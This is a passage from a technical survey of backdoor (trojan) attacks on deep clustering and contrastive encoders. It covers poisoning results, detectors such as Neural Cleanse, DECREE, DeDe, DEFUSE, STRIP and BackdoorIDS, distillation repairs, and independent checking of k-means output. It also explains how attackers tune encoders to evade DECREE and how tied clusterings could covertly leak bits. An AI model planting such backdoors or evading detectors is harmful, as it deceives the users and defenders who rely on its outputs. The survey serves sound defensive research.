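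|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 24.0 | 36.6 |
| 5% | 42.3 | 25.3 | 40.5 |
| 10% | 40.6 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| 15% | 41.2 | 25.6 | 37.2 |
| 20% | 41.4 | 24.7 | 35.1 |

Accuracy is back to normal at 15% and 20% poison, although more poison should do at least as much harm. NMI and ARI barely change. Zhou and colleagues treat the drop as real and attribute it to dog breeds being hard to separate. They report no repeated runs or margins of error, so their data cannot show how much accuracy varies by chance.

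Other work gives a rough idea of how much accuracy varies between runs. *MiCE* (2021) reports standard deviations of 3.0 and 1.7 points for two contrastive methods, each run five times on the same dog images. *Language-Assisted Image Clustering Guided by Discriminative Relational Signals and Adaptive Semantic Centers* (2026) reports 2.5 and 1.1 for two newer methods. None of these is the method that Zhou and colleagues attacked. *Learning Representation for Clustering via Prototype Scattering and Positive Sampling* (2021) reports repeated runs of that method on easier images, where its accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

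With the largest of these figures, 3.0, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.0 × √2, or 4.2 points. The drop of 11.5 points is 2.7 times that. Chance would seldom produce such a drop in any one comparison, but this is the worst of twelve poisoned models, and deep clustering may well have more bad runs than a normal distribution would give.

Results also vary between laboratories. Li and colleagues reported 42.9% accuracy on the dog images, and *C3* (Sadeghi, Hojjati and Armanfard, 2022) reports 42.1% from rerunning their code. The clean model of Zhou and colleagues scored 36.6%, about six points lower. On STL-10 the gap from the original result is ten points, possibly because Li and colleagues also trained on 100,000 extra unlabelled images. A defender who used the published accuracy as a reference would have wrongly flagged the clean model.

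The three scores for the 10% model are also hard to reconcile with each other. There are 1,300 images of every breed. If the k clusters were equally large too, then for large samples

accuracy ≥ ARI + (1 − ARI)/k.

To see why, let p be the share of all images that belong to a given breed and a given cluster. When breeds and clusters all have the same size, the table of these shares is a weighted average of one-to-one pairings between breeds and clusters. The best pairing must do at least as well as the average, which is k · Σp². Rewriting this in terms of the ARI gives the formula. With an ARI of 0.231 and 15 clusters, accuracy must be at least 28.2%, but the reported figure is 25.1%. All the other rows satisfy the formula easily.

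If 25.1% is correct, the clusters must have been unequal in size, even though the training objective includes a term that discourages this. A defender could see unequal clusters without labels. But the figure may be a misprint for 35.1%, which would fit well. Misprints do occur in results for this dataset. For an older method, Sadeghi and colleagues give an accuracy of 0.038 where Li and colleagues give 0.383.

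An unlucky run or a misprint looks more likely than a symptom of a trojan. Repeated runs would settle the question. With one clean run, the ranking test described earlier cannot give a p-value below 1/2, and reaching 5% takes at least 19 clean runs. Li and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor to train on the dog images, so 19 runs would take roughly 24 days on that processor, or a day or two on a small computing cluster. It would make sense to repeat the 10% model as well.

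### Without the true labels

All these scores depend on the true categories, so a defender without labels would need a reference model for comparison instead. Zhou and colleagues do not report how closely their clean and poisoned models agree, and models with similar accuracy may still group the data differently.

On ImageNet-10, the clean model classified about 89.5% of the ordinary images correctly, and the 10% model about 88.4%. Both must have been right on at least 77.9% of the images and disagreed on at least 1.1%, so the number of disagreements could be anywhere from 143 to nearly 2,900. On the dog images, the accuracies are so low that they put almost no limit on agreement. The attack therefore leaves the quality of the ordinary clusters intact but may still move many individual images. Whether it moves more than a clean rerun would is unknown but fairly easy to test.

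Once triggered images arrive, a reference model trained on clean data becomes very useful for comparison. One trained on the poisoned images would share the trojan. Going by the accuracies above, at 10% poisoning the suspect model and the clean one must disagree on at least 16% of triggered images on ImageNet-10 and 64% on STL-10. That much disagreement would be easy to notice across a batch, but a single triggered image could easily go undetected, since even the clean model puts about one ordinary image in ten in the wrong cluster.

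Cluster sizes may not help much in detecting trojans. Images that all carry the same trigger might enlarge one cluster, but ten kinds of trigger spread over ten categories could leave the sizes nearly unchanged.

Detection is much easier for someone who already knows the trigger. Dai and colleagues wanted to use these attacks as watermarks, so that the owner of a dataset could prove that someone had trained on it. They measured how similar a model's outputs were to each other for a varied set of images, first without the trigger and then with it. In a poisoned encoder, the trigger makes the outputs for unrelated images more similar. With noisy alignment and one common training method, average similarity rose by 0.55 on a scale where identical outputs score 1, compared with at most 0.05 in encoders trained on other data. Even a trojan too weak to be of much use to an attacker can leave a clear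 trace: the attack of Saha and colleagues, which seldom fooled the classifier on the same small images, raised similarity by 0.16, against about 0.04 for encoders trained on other data. A defender, however, does not know the trigger.

Zhou and colleagues did not test any detectors on their clustering models. Some detectors exist for encoders. For example, *DEFUSE* (2026) is designed to identify triggered inputs.

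### Looking at the training images

The simplest check is to look at some of the training images. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers about 5% of the picture at the 224 × 224 size the clustering method uses. A person who looks through a random sample has a 99% chance of seeing at least one patch after the following number of images.

| Training images poisoned | Images to look at |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21 |
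| 10% | 44 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 0.5% | 919 |

The number of images someone must inspect to find the patch depends on how rare the poisoned images are, not on the size of the dataset. If the patch appears on one image in 200, a person can find it without inspecting every image, even though Saha and colleagues are surely right that nobody can have inspected all of the billion Instagram images behind one well-known encoder. The person must also recognise the patch as suspicious and not mistake it for a logo or a fault in the file. In the experiments by Saha and colleagues, the attack had almost no effect when fewer than one image in 2,000 carried the patch. However, a targeted attack on a very large dataset can stay below that rate and still use hundreds of images, and they suspect that a few hundred might be enough for the attack to work.

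Fainter triggers are a bigger problem for this check. Zhou and colleagues also tried four such triggers, which blend in another image, add a wave pattern, warp the picture slightly or change its frequencies. With 10% of ImageNet-10 poisoned, these lowered accuracy on triggered images to between 81.7% and 85.8%, compared with 73.3% for the patches. The same models scored between 86.9% and 89.5% on ordinary images. Changing the size of the patch also weakened the attack. Accuracy on triggered images was 82.9% with a patch of 40 × 40 pixels and 79.4% with one of 60 × 60, perhaps because the larger patch hid too much of the picture.

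This looks like the conflict between stealth and reliability that Geigel expected, but the encoder attacks do not show the same conflict. Dai and colleagues measured how closely the poisoned images resembled the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Noisy alignment, one of the two strongest attacks, scored between 0.12 and 0.22, and its images would stand out at once. BLTO scored 0.95 on the small images, where the change is close to invisible, and still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Nobody seems to have tried BLTO on a clustering system, but the trigger in the next attack on clustering may be harder to see than a coloured square.

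### Repair by distillation

Zhou and colleagues tested a repair based on knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The student starts as the poisoned model, and the teacher is a clean one. For 50 passes, the student learns to give clean images the same cluster probabilities as the teacher. These images carry no triggers, so the training no longer reinforces the link between a trigger and a cluster.

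The repair raised accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 images from 73.3% to 85.8%, NMI from 55.7% to 78.6%, and ARI from 51.7% to 74.8%. The clean model's accuracy on such images is 89.0%, so the repair recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy. Zhou and colleagues call this a mitigation and not a complete solution, which is fair because they tested it only on ImageNet-10, where the attack had done the least damage, and they don't report how well the repaired model groups ordinary images.

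A more serious limitation is that the defender needs hand-screened clean images amounting to about 10% of the dataset, as well as a teacher trained without any poison. A defender who has a clean teacher for the same task could use it in place of the suspect model, or keep it as a reference and look for inputs on which the two disagree.

The earlier repair by Saha and colleagues avoids this because it uses the poisoned model itself as the teacher. A new student model is trained to reproduce the poisoned encoder's similarities between clean images. None of these images contains the trigger, so the student has little opportunity to learn its effect. Saha and colleagues tested the repair on encoders trained with 1% of the images poisoned. These encoders put an average of 1,683 patched test images in the target category.

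| Clean images used, as a share of the dataset | Patched images put in the target category | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1,683 | 50.1% |
| 25% | 38 | 44.6% |
| 10% | 45 | 38.3% |
| 5% | 54 | 32.1% |

Even the smallest clean set nearly removed the trojan, but it left the student much worse at its ordinary job. Nobody has yet reported trying this version on a clustering system. It doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, or even whether there is one, so a cautious user could apply it to any encoder from an untrusted source. But the many encoders without a trojan would lose a similar amount of accuracy.

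## Searching for an unknown trigger by queries

Repairing every suspect encoder as a precaution reduces accuracy, so most defenders would first want to know whether a trigger exists. The obvious test is to feed the learner many inputs and see whether any of them causes odd behaviour.

### Why random testing fails

Suppose a fraction p of the test inputs would activate the trojan. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

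(1 − p)ⁿ.

To have less than a 5% chance of missing the trojan, the defender needs about 3/p tests, where p is the fraction of inputs that activate it, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. That is about 300 tests if 1 input in 100 activates the trojan, and about 3 million if 1 in a million does.

But the attacker chooses the trigger, and can make p far smaller than that. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a trojan triggered by a 4 × 4-pixel white square in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit. Real digits almost never reach the corner, so p is practically zero for ordinary input. If the defender instead tests random images in which each pixel is black or white with equal probability, all 16 pixels are white once in 65,536 images, and the defender needs about 197,000 tests. If the trojan required each pixel to have one exact shade out of 256,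 the odds would fall to 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸, too low for random testing to be practical.

If 300 test inputs activate no trojan, a defender can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such inputs would. This is not very reassuring, since any competent attacker would have chosen a trigger that rare.

Clustering makes this search harder in two ways. First, the formula holds only if the defender notices every activation of the trojan, but without labels a single record in the wrong group looks like an ordinary mistake. If the defender notices only one activation in five, they need 1,500 tests instead of 300. Second, in Geigel's k-means attack the trigger is a property of the whole clustering, so each test requires a complete run on a new dataset.

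### Reconstructing a trigger for each class

Wang and colleagues used optimisation to search for the trigger instead of relying on luck. In a trojaned classifier, one small patch is enough to send almost any image into the attacker's class. Their method, Neural Cleanse, takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that would send almost any image into it.

The patch has two parts, a pattern and a mask m, which is 0 where the original pixel stays and 1 where the pattern replaces it:

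new pixel = (1 − m) · old pixel + m · pattern pixel.

The program adjusts both parts to minimise

classification error for the chosen class + λ · (sum of all the m values).

The first term makes the patch work and the second keeps it small. The program tunes λ so that the patch sends more than 99% of the clean images into the chosen class. After doing this for every class, the defender has a list of patch sizes and checks whether any of them is abnormally small, using

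anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. A class with a small patch and an index above 2 counts as infected.

Suppose ten classes need patches of 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 pixels. The median is 80 and the MAD is 10. The first class has an index of 68/14.8, or 4.6, so the defender flags it. The second has an index of only 1.3.

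Wang and colleagues tested six infected models and six matching clean ones. Every infected model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because by the same formula as before, a test that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still pass all six about 5% of the time. The method is less precise at identifying the infected class than at identifying infected models. In a system that recognised 1,283 faces, it found the infected class but also flagged 23 uninfected ones.

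The recovered patch doesn't have to match the attacker's. In one model, the real trigger was 3,481 pixels in size, while the recovered one was only 311 and in a different part of the image, yet it still activated the trojan. This helps the defender a great deal, because the search only has to find a patch that works.

### What changes when the classes are clusters

Neural Cleanse needs correctly labelled images, which a clustering user doesn't have. The user could instead treat the model's own groups as the classes. *The Platonic Defense* objects that this kind of substitute only suits a closed, finite set of labels. The objection is fair for a general-purpose encoder, but a fitted clustering model with k groups has such a set.

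The arbitrary numbering of the groups doesn't matter either, as long as the model stays fixed during the search. If the program refits the model on every batch, the patched images help form the groups, and the number 3 may refer to a different group at each step.

The outlier test is a bigger problem. With only two groups, as in all of Geigel's k-means runs, both patch sizes are equally far from their median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. It can never reach 2, even if one patch is a hundred times smaller than the other.

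Wang and colleagues also assume that most classes are uninfected. Zhou and colleagues gave every category its own trigger in their main attack on contrastive clustering, so every cluster might have a shortcut and none would stand out. If the defender has a clean reference model, it would be better in both cases to compare the patch sizes with those for that model.

Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2024), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, look for trojans without comparing classes. They take images that belong to none of the classes, alter them slightly to make the classifier as confident as possible, and measure how far its confidence rises. The confidence tends to rise further in a trojaned classifier. The method judged 90.7% of models correctly when the defender had some clean training images and 79.4% without any.

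The method could in principle work on contrastive clustering, which gives a probability for each cluster, but plain k-means gives no probabilities. The method uses the smallest alteration that raises a clean model's average confidence from 1/k to 0.5, where k is the number of clusters. With two clusters, 1/k is already 0.5, so this rule would require no alteration.

### Searching an encoder directly

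A scan of the clusters can also miss a trojan in the encoder underneath. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, modified an encoder so that any image with the trigger would have nearly the same representation as one picture of the digit 1. They then built three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse gave the classifier for digits an index of 2.18, just above the threshold. The classifiers for traffic signs and everyday objects, which had no class for the attacker's target, got only 1.49 and 1.23. Similarly, a scan of customer or malware clusters might find nothing if the target doesn't correspond to any of them.

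The paper's own method, DECREE, therefore has no target class. It looks for the smallest patch that gives different images nearly identical representations. Adding the attacker's trigger to 1,024 random images raised the average similarity of their representations from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a trojaned one, on a scale where identical representations score 1. DECREE searches for a patch that raises the average above 0.99 and flags the encoder if the patch is smaller than a tenth of the image.

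It caught 330 of 333 trojaned encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones, taking 15 to 20 seconds per encoder on small networks. It needs only unlabelled images, and 50 were enough in one test. These results are very good, but if only 1 encoder in 1,000 had a trojan, about 5% of the alarms would be real.

The trojans were also strong. For the attacks that used an image as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose trigger worked at least 99% of the time. DECREE missed the patch attack of Saha and colleagues, which succeeded less than 10% of the time in this test. It also missed CTRL, which hides a faint trigger in the frequencies of the whole image.

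The second miss matters more now than it did in 2023. Feng and colleagues tried two other image-wide triggers on encoders, with success rates of only about 10%, but BLTO has since shown that a nearly invisible trigger can work reliably.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the encoder to keep triggered images apart. The table shows the averages for ten encoders at each setting.

| Weight on evading DECREE | Size of recovered patch, as a share of the image | Success of the trigger |
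|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 93.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 69.9% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 31.0% |

Stealth and reliability do conflict here, at least for this way of evading the search. An attacker who accepts a trigger that works 70% of the time would get past the 10% threshold.

DECREE might struggle with the contrastive clustering attack for the same reason. At 10% poisoning, the model trained on ImageNet-10 still put 73% of the triggered images in the right cluster, so the attacker's patches can't have made nearly all images look alike. DECREE might also raise false alarms, because training a clustering model pulls images into a few tight groups, and a clean model may have dense regions that a small patch can reach. The threshold of a tenth would have to be checked against clean clustering models first.

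### Rebuilding the image from its representation

A defender can check each input as it arrives instead of judging the encoder. In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) train a decoder to rebuild images from the suspect encoder's output. If a trigger makes the encoder represent a cat as an aeroplane, the rebuilt image should look unlike a cat, and the large difference between it and the input reveals the trojan.

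A representation is too compressed for the decoder to recover a whole image from it alone, so the decoder also gets a few pieces of the original. It usually gets 10% of the image in training but only about 1% in use, which forces it to rely on the representation. The method is supposed to raise an alarm when the decoder's error exceeds 1.5 times the average in training.

Half of the images in the main test carried a trigger. Like BadEncoder, DRUPE modifies the encoder, but it also makes the representations of triggered images resemble those of ordinary images. CLIP Backdoor and BadCLIP attack encoders trained on pairs of images and captions.

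| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| CTRL | 87.2% | 12.8% |
| DRUPE | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| CLIP Backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| BadCLIP | 85.0% | 14.9% |

The two figures in each row add up to 100%, or very nearly. A threshold of 1.5 times the training error would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The threshold seems to have been set where the two error rates were equal, and finding that point requires knowing which images carry the trigger. A real defender would not know this and should expect a worse balance between the two kinds of error. Even with the figures for BadEncoder, only 12% of the alarms would be real if 1% of the incoming images carried a trigger.

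A later test gave much less favourable results. *DEFUSE*, whose own detector also rebuilds images, compared several methods on larger images. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.5 if half of the images carried a trigger.

| Attack | DECREE | DeDe | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack of Saha and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
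| CTRL | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| CLIP Backdoor | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The comparison is a little unfair to DECREE, which Feng and colleagues designed to judge encoders, not single images. The paper attributes DeDe's poor result to image size, because the decoder produces poor images at 224 × 224 pixels. That may not fully explain the result, since Hou and colleagues report using images of the same size in their tests on CLIP Backdoor, where DeDe made no mistakes.

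DEFUSE replaces the decoder with a large image generator already trained on natural pictures. It then uses a trusted encoder to compare the content of the original and rebuilt images, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. It caught 75.5% to 98.0% of the triggered images, depending on the attack. The paper reports precision instead of a false-alarm rate. If half of the test images were triggered, as the weaker detectors' scores suggest, DEFUSE also flagged 8% to 23% of the clean ones.

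That would be too many for most uses. In a harder test, only 1% of the images were infected and each defence could discard up to 10% of the data. Every defence failed except DEFUSE and a density-based detector, and both worked only against CLIP Backdoor.

*The Platonic Defense* doesn't rebuild anything. It compares the suspect encoder's representation of an image with those from two trusted encoders. A small network learns from clean images which representations belong together, using deliberately mismatched pairs as counterexamples, and gives each new image a score for how badly the encoders disagree. The paper proves that, with a suitable threshold, the chance of missing a mismatch is at most

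exp(−γ² / 8κ²),

where γ is the gap between the average scores of mismatched and matched images and κ measures how much the scores vary. If γ is four times κ, the bound is 13.5%. At eight times, it is 0.03%.

The guarantee is limited because the proof assumes random mismatches, in which the suspect's output comes from one image and the trusted outputs come from another. An attacker can choose the target, and a trigger that makes the suspect treat one breed of dog as a similar breed would cause much less disagreement than one that makes it treat a dog as a lorry.

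### Disturbing the input and watching the assignment

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is one of the oldest methods and seems the easiest to transfer to clustering. It overlays other images on each incoming image and records the classes that the model predicts. The predictions for an ordinary image should vary with the overlay, but a strong trigger overrides the overlays and keeps the prediction constant. *STRIP* measures this variation as the entropy of the predicted classes and treats low entropy as a sign of a trigger. If the predictions for 100 overlaid copies are spread evenly over ten classes, the entropy is 3.32 bits. If all 100 copies are assigned to the same class, it is 0.

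This test would work equally well with cluster numbers, because it doesn't use the meaning of the classes. The defender needs the cluster assignments, some images to overlay and enough clean inputs to learn what entropy is normal.

It wouldn't work well on plain k-means, though. In the six-point example, the centroids are at (1, 2) and (10, 2). If we average a new record at (100, 2) with each of the six points, every average has a first coordinate of at least 50.5, so all six join the right-hand group and the entropy is 0. A sound program would do the same with any distant record, so on k-means a constant assignment is a sign of an outlier, not a trojan. If one group is much larger than the other, even the averages for an ordinary record in the larger group might rarely be assigned to the smaller one.

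Deep clustering is more promising, because the encoder can learn to react to a small patch whatever else is in the image. The check would still miss triggers that work only on certain images, or that stop working when something faintly covers them.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks an image's representation instead of its predicted class, and masks the image gradually instead of overlaying other images on it. The method divides the image into 256 squares and masks them one at a time in random order, stopping after three quarters because even clean images' representations change sharply beyond that. A clean image's representation drifts steadily, whereas a triggered image's hardly moves at first, because the encoder responds almost entirely to the trigger, and then jumps once the masks cover enough of the trigger to disable it.

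To detect the jump, they run DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points within a set radius of each other, on the sequence of representations. The radius is the average distance among the first five representations multiplied by a scaling factor. They flag the image if the sequence forms more than one cluster. A trigger confined to one square has only a 2% chance (5 in 256) of disappearing in the first five steps and distorting the radius.

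The method needs no extra images or trusted encoder. Huang and colleagues report better results than earlier detectors on both patch triggers and triggers blended into the whole image. But someone has to choose the scaling factor. A low factor catches more triggers but raises more false alarms, and large pretrained encoders need a different value from small ones. The check also takes about 190 queries per image.

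### Which of these are black-box checks

All of these methods work without the source code, but some need the fitted model itself. Neural Cleanse, DECREE and the method of Mirzaei and colleagues use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. Normally, only someone with the fitted model can calculate them.

| Method | What it judges | Access to the suspect | Other data or models | Black-box? |
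|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Model | Gradients | Correctly labelled images | No |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | Model | Gradients | Images from outside the classes, a clean classifier | No |
| DECREE | Model | Gradients | Unlabelled images | No |
| DeDe | Each input | Representations | Unlabelled images, at most slightly poisoned | Yes |
| DEFUSE | Each input | Representations | Public images, an image generator, a trusted encoder | Yes |
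| The Platonic Defense | Each input | Representations | Clean images, trusted encoders | Yes |
| BackdoorIDS | Each input | Representations | None | Yes |
| STRIP | Each input | Predicted classes | Images to overlay | Yes |

A defender who can only query the network could try to estimate the gradients by changing one value at a time. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the mask and pattern together have 200,704 values, so each step of the search would take about that many queries. The method would work even less well if the model returned only cluster assignments, because a tiny change to one value almost never moves an image to another cluster, so the estimated gradient would be zero nearly everywhere.

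None of the black-box methods can detect a trojan until a triggered input arrives, so they can't rule one out before the model is used. Most also need the encoder's representations, which a clustering service that returns only a group number doesn't supply. Customers of such a service can use only a STRIP-style check.

The newest of these detectors, BackdoorIDS, *The Platonic Defense* and *DEFUSE*, all appeared in 2026 and were tested on encoders and the classifiers or captioning systems built on them. None of the detectors in the table seems to have been tried on a clustering model. The poisoned models of Zhou and colleagues would be a good first test for STRIP. It would probably do well on STL-10, where the triggers moved nearly every image, and less well on ImageNet-10, where most images stayed in the right cluster despite the trigger.

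### Inspecting weights or probing behaviour

The largest comparison of approaches comes from the US programme TrojAI, which started in 2020. Its teams received trained models and had to identify those with trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the trojan, as Neural Cleanse does.

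Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models for which the teams had reference sets. It worked less well on large models, where the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion took far more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

This favours probing behaviour over inspecting weights, but it doesn't show that black-box checks work, because trigger inversion usually needs access to the network as well. The models were also mostly supervised. They classified images, detected objects, answered questions or had learned to play simple games, and the programme had no clustering round. Reese and colleagues found that a technique developed for one kind of AI often failed on another and took significant work to adapt, so the results may not apply to clustering.

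The best weight-based results depend on having many example models already known to be clean or trojaned. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, first tested whether trojaned models have larger weights, as might be expected because they react strongly to a small trigger. On one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights predicted trojans no better than chance, and a classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time. They did much better by selecting the thousand or so individual weights that best separated known clean models from known trojaned ones.

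In most TrojAI rounds, all models of one type started from the same pretrained network, so a given weight had a similar role in each. Models trained from random starting weights have their internal units in arbitrary order, much as clusters are numbered arbitrarily. On such models, the method could be little better than guessing until Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each layer by size.

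A clustering user has no such library of example models. Huster and colleagues concentrated on rounds with at least 40 example models of each type. Li and colleagues needed 30 hours per model. At that rate, training 40 contrastive clustering models on the dog images would take about 50 days on a single graphics processor. Half of them would need trojans, and the user would have to guess what kind. Mirzaei and colleagues note that detectors trained on example models do well on attacks they were trained on but fail to generalise to new ones.

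TrojAI also found that clean models can develop triggers without tampering. A classifier whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this as if someone had planted it. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. Trigger inversion may therefore find a small, effective patch in a model that nobody has tampered with, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

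The problem is likely to be worse in clustering. With labels, a defender can show that grass is the wrong reason to call something a cow. But a clustering model that groups photographs by their backgrounds is not wrong by its own objective, so a patch of grass that moves a picture from one group to another may be something a model without a trojan should respond to.

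## Checking results independently and watching the program run

A defender can check each answer as it arrives. This works as well on a batch that contains the trigger as on any other, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger or find it through random testing.

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed this idea for programs in general. Their checker is a second program that receives the input and the first program's answer. If the first program is correct on every input, the checker must accept. If the answer it received is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability. To check a sorted list, for example, the checker only has to confirm that the numbers are in order and are the same numbers as in the input. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be faster than any program that solves the problem, so that it couldn't solve the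 problem again and repeat the same mistake. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes checking as a compromise between proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

### Checking a k-means answer

When a k-means run finishes, every record should be in the group with the nearest centroid, and every centroid should be the mean of its group. With n records, k clusters and d columns, checking the first condition takes about n · k · d multiplications and checking the second takes about n · d additions. For 70,000 images of 784 pixels and ten clusters, that is about 549 million multiplications and 55 million additions, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. The check takes as much computation as one pass of k-means, and most programs make many passes from several starts.

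The defender has to allow for rounding. When Bertrand and colleagues ran scikit-learn's k-means on several threads, 30 times on each of six datasets, the results differed by only about 10⁻¹⁴ and every record kept its cluster. A defender could therefore ignore differences below one part in a billion and still flag any record that has clearly changed groups.

The nearest-centroid check is much more sensitive than a similarity score. If a payload moved 20 of 10,000 records out of the middle of their group, the adjusted Rand index would barely change, but the check would flag all 20. Recalculating the centroids to match the altered groups would not help the attacker, because the 20 records would still be nearer to their old group.

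In deep clustering, the check covers only the last step. A trojan in the encoder can give a triggered image of a dog the representation of an aeroplane. That representation is nearest to the aeroplane centroid, so the cluster assignment passes the check.

### Answers that pass the check

A k-means answer can meet both conditions and still be poor. Suppose k is 2 and the records are the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1). Splitting left from right puts the centroids at (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5), and the sum of squared distances from the records to their centroids is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Splitting bottom from top puts them at (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the sum is 4 × 4 = 16. The second answer also meets both conditions, because each corner is 2 away from its own centroid and 2.24 from the other.

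The defender therefore has to compare objective values as well. The lowest possible value is usually unknown, because finding the best k-means clustering is NP-hard, as *Privacy-Preserving Vertical K-Means Clustering* (2025) notes, which means that no known method is fast on every dataset. In practice, the defender can run a trusted copy from several starting points and see if it finds a clustering with a lower value.

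This works very well for the rectangle. If the copy picks two of the four corners at random as its first centroids, it gets stuck at 16 only when both are on the same short side, as in 2 of the 6 possible pairs. The chance that ten starts all get stuck is (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. If a suspect program is supposed to keep the best of ten random starts but still ends at 16, something is almost certainly wrong with it.

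Comparing objective values doesn't help when two answers are equally good. If the data points are the corners of the unit square, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), splitting left from right and splitting bottom from top both give a value of 1, and every other split into two groups gives a higher one. A compromised program could choose between these two answers by a secret rule, such as splitting left from right unless the trigger is present. No quality score based on distances would reveal this, because rotating the square by 90 degrees turns one answer into the other.

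The choice between equally good clusterings could matter to people whose records are grouped together, and it could also carry a message to anyone who sees the output. A square of four records split into two clusters can carry one bit, because there are two equally good ways to split it. Twenty such squares, far apart and with k set to 40, have 2²⁰ equally good clusterings, so a program could leak 20 bits through the grouping of 80 records while always returning an optimal clustering. Real data rarely contain so many exact ties, and an attacker who used nearly optimal clusterings instead would be easier to catch.

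### Rerunning a trusted copy

A trusted copy can expose the secret rule if it uses the same data, starting centroids and tie-breaking rule. Correct k-means always splits the square left from right when the centroids start at (0, 0) and (1, 0). A program that starts there and returns the other split has not followed the algorithm, even though its answer is just as good.

The tie-breaking rule matters if the starting centroids are (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the other two corners are equally near to both. If ties go to the first centroid, (1, 1) ends up alone in its cluster, and if they go to the second, (0, 0) ends up alone. Both results are stable and have the same sum of squared distances, 1.33, so two correct programs can give different results. Bertrand and colleagues recommend fixing the rule in advance, for example by always choosing the first centroid in the list.

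The defender should also choose the starting centroids. If the suspect program chooses them and reports them afterwards, the attacker can have it pick a start that leads to the desired answer, and the trusted copy will give the same answer. One solution is to calculate the start from the data by a fixed method. *Deterministic Initialization of the K-Means Algorithm Using Hierarchical Clustering* (2013) recommends this whenever every run must give exactly the same clustering. A fixed method can also save time because it needs only one run. On one large dataset, such a method took 12.5 seconds, about a twenty-seventh of the time needed for 100 runs of a random method.

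The copy should ideally come from a different source than the suspect program, so that the two don't share a trojan. Another company's or community's version of k-means is an obvious candidate, but these versions disagree for many reasons other than trojans. In *Implementation-induced Inconsistency and Nondeterminism in Deterministic Clustering Algorithms*, Yin, Neamtiu and colleagues gave four popular toolkits the same starting centroids on about 500 datasets and counted the datasets on which each pair disagreed.

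| Settings | R against each of the other three | Scikit-learn, Matlab and TensorFlow against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each toolkit's defaults | 369 to 376 | 29 to 82 |
| Same limit of 100 passes | 15 to 21 | 4 to 31 |
| Also no ties in the first pass | 13 to 16 | 6 to 23 |

R stops after 10 passes by default, whereas scikit-learn allows 300. Raising R's limit removed most of its disagreements. Many of the rest came from ties, because scikit-learn assigns a tied record to the centroid with the higher number, while Matlab leaves it in its current cluster. Even with the best-matched settings, two toolkits could produce very different clusterings of the same data, with an adjusted Rand index as low as 0.31.

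Toolkits differ in accuracy much more often when each chooses its own starting centroids. In *Statistically Rigorous Testing of Clustering Implementations*, Yin, Musco and colleagues ran toolkits 30 times on each of 162 datasets and tested whether their accuracy differed at the 5% significance level. With shared starting centroids, pairs that did not include R differed on at most 9 datasets. When each toolkit chose its own using k-means++, a version that spreads out the first centroids, 17 of the 21 pairs differed on at least 96 datasets.

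In one example, almost any defender judging by output alone would have mistaken a sound program for a sabotaged one. On a set of DNA sequences, ten toolkit configurations found the correct groups in every run, but the toolkit Weka never scored above 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Weka's developers attributed the low scores to a default setting that rescales the columns.

The same problem affects programs that learn from labels. In *Differential testing for machine learning*, Herbold and Tunkel (2022) compared classifiers across four libraries. They found so many deviations that only a lenient test, which looked for statistically significant differences in the predicted classes, avoided a large number of failures. A test that lenient would miss a payload that moves a few records.

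It is probably best for the defender to write the trusted copy. Basic k-means takes only a few dozen lines of code, and the defender can give it the same stopping and tie-breaking rules that the suspect program is supposed to follow. The defender needs accurate documentation for this, but doesn't need to read the suspect program's code.

### Why maps and deep clustering are harder to rerun

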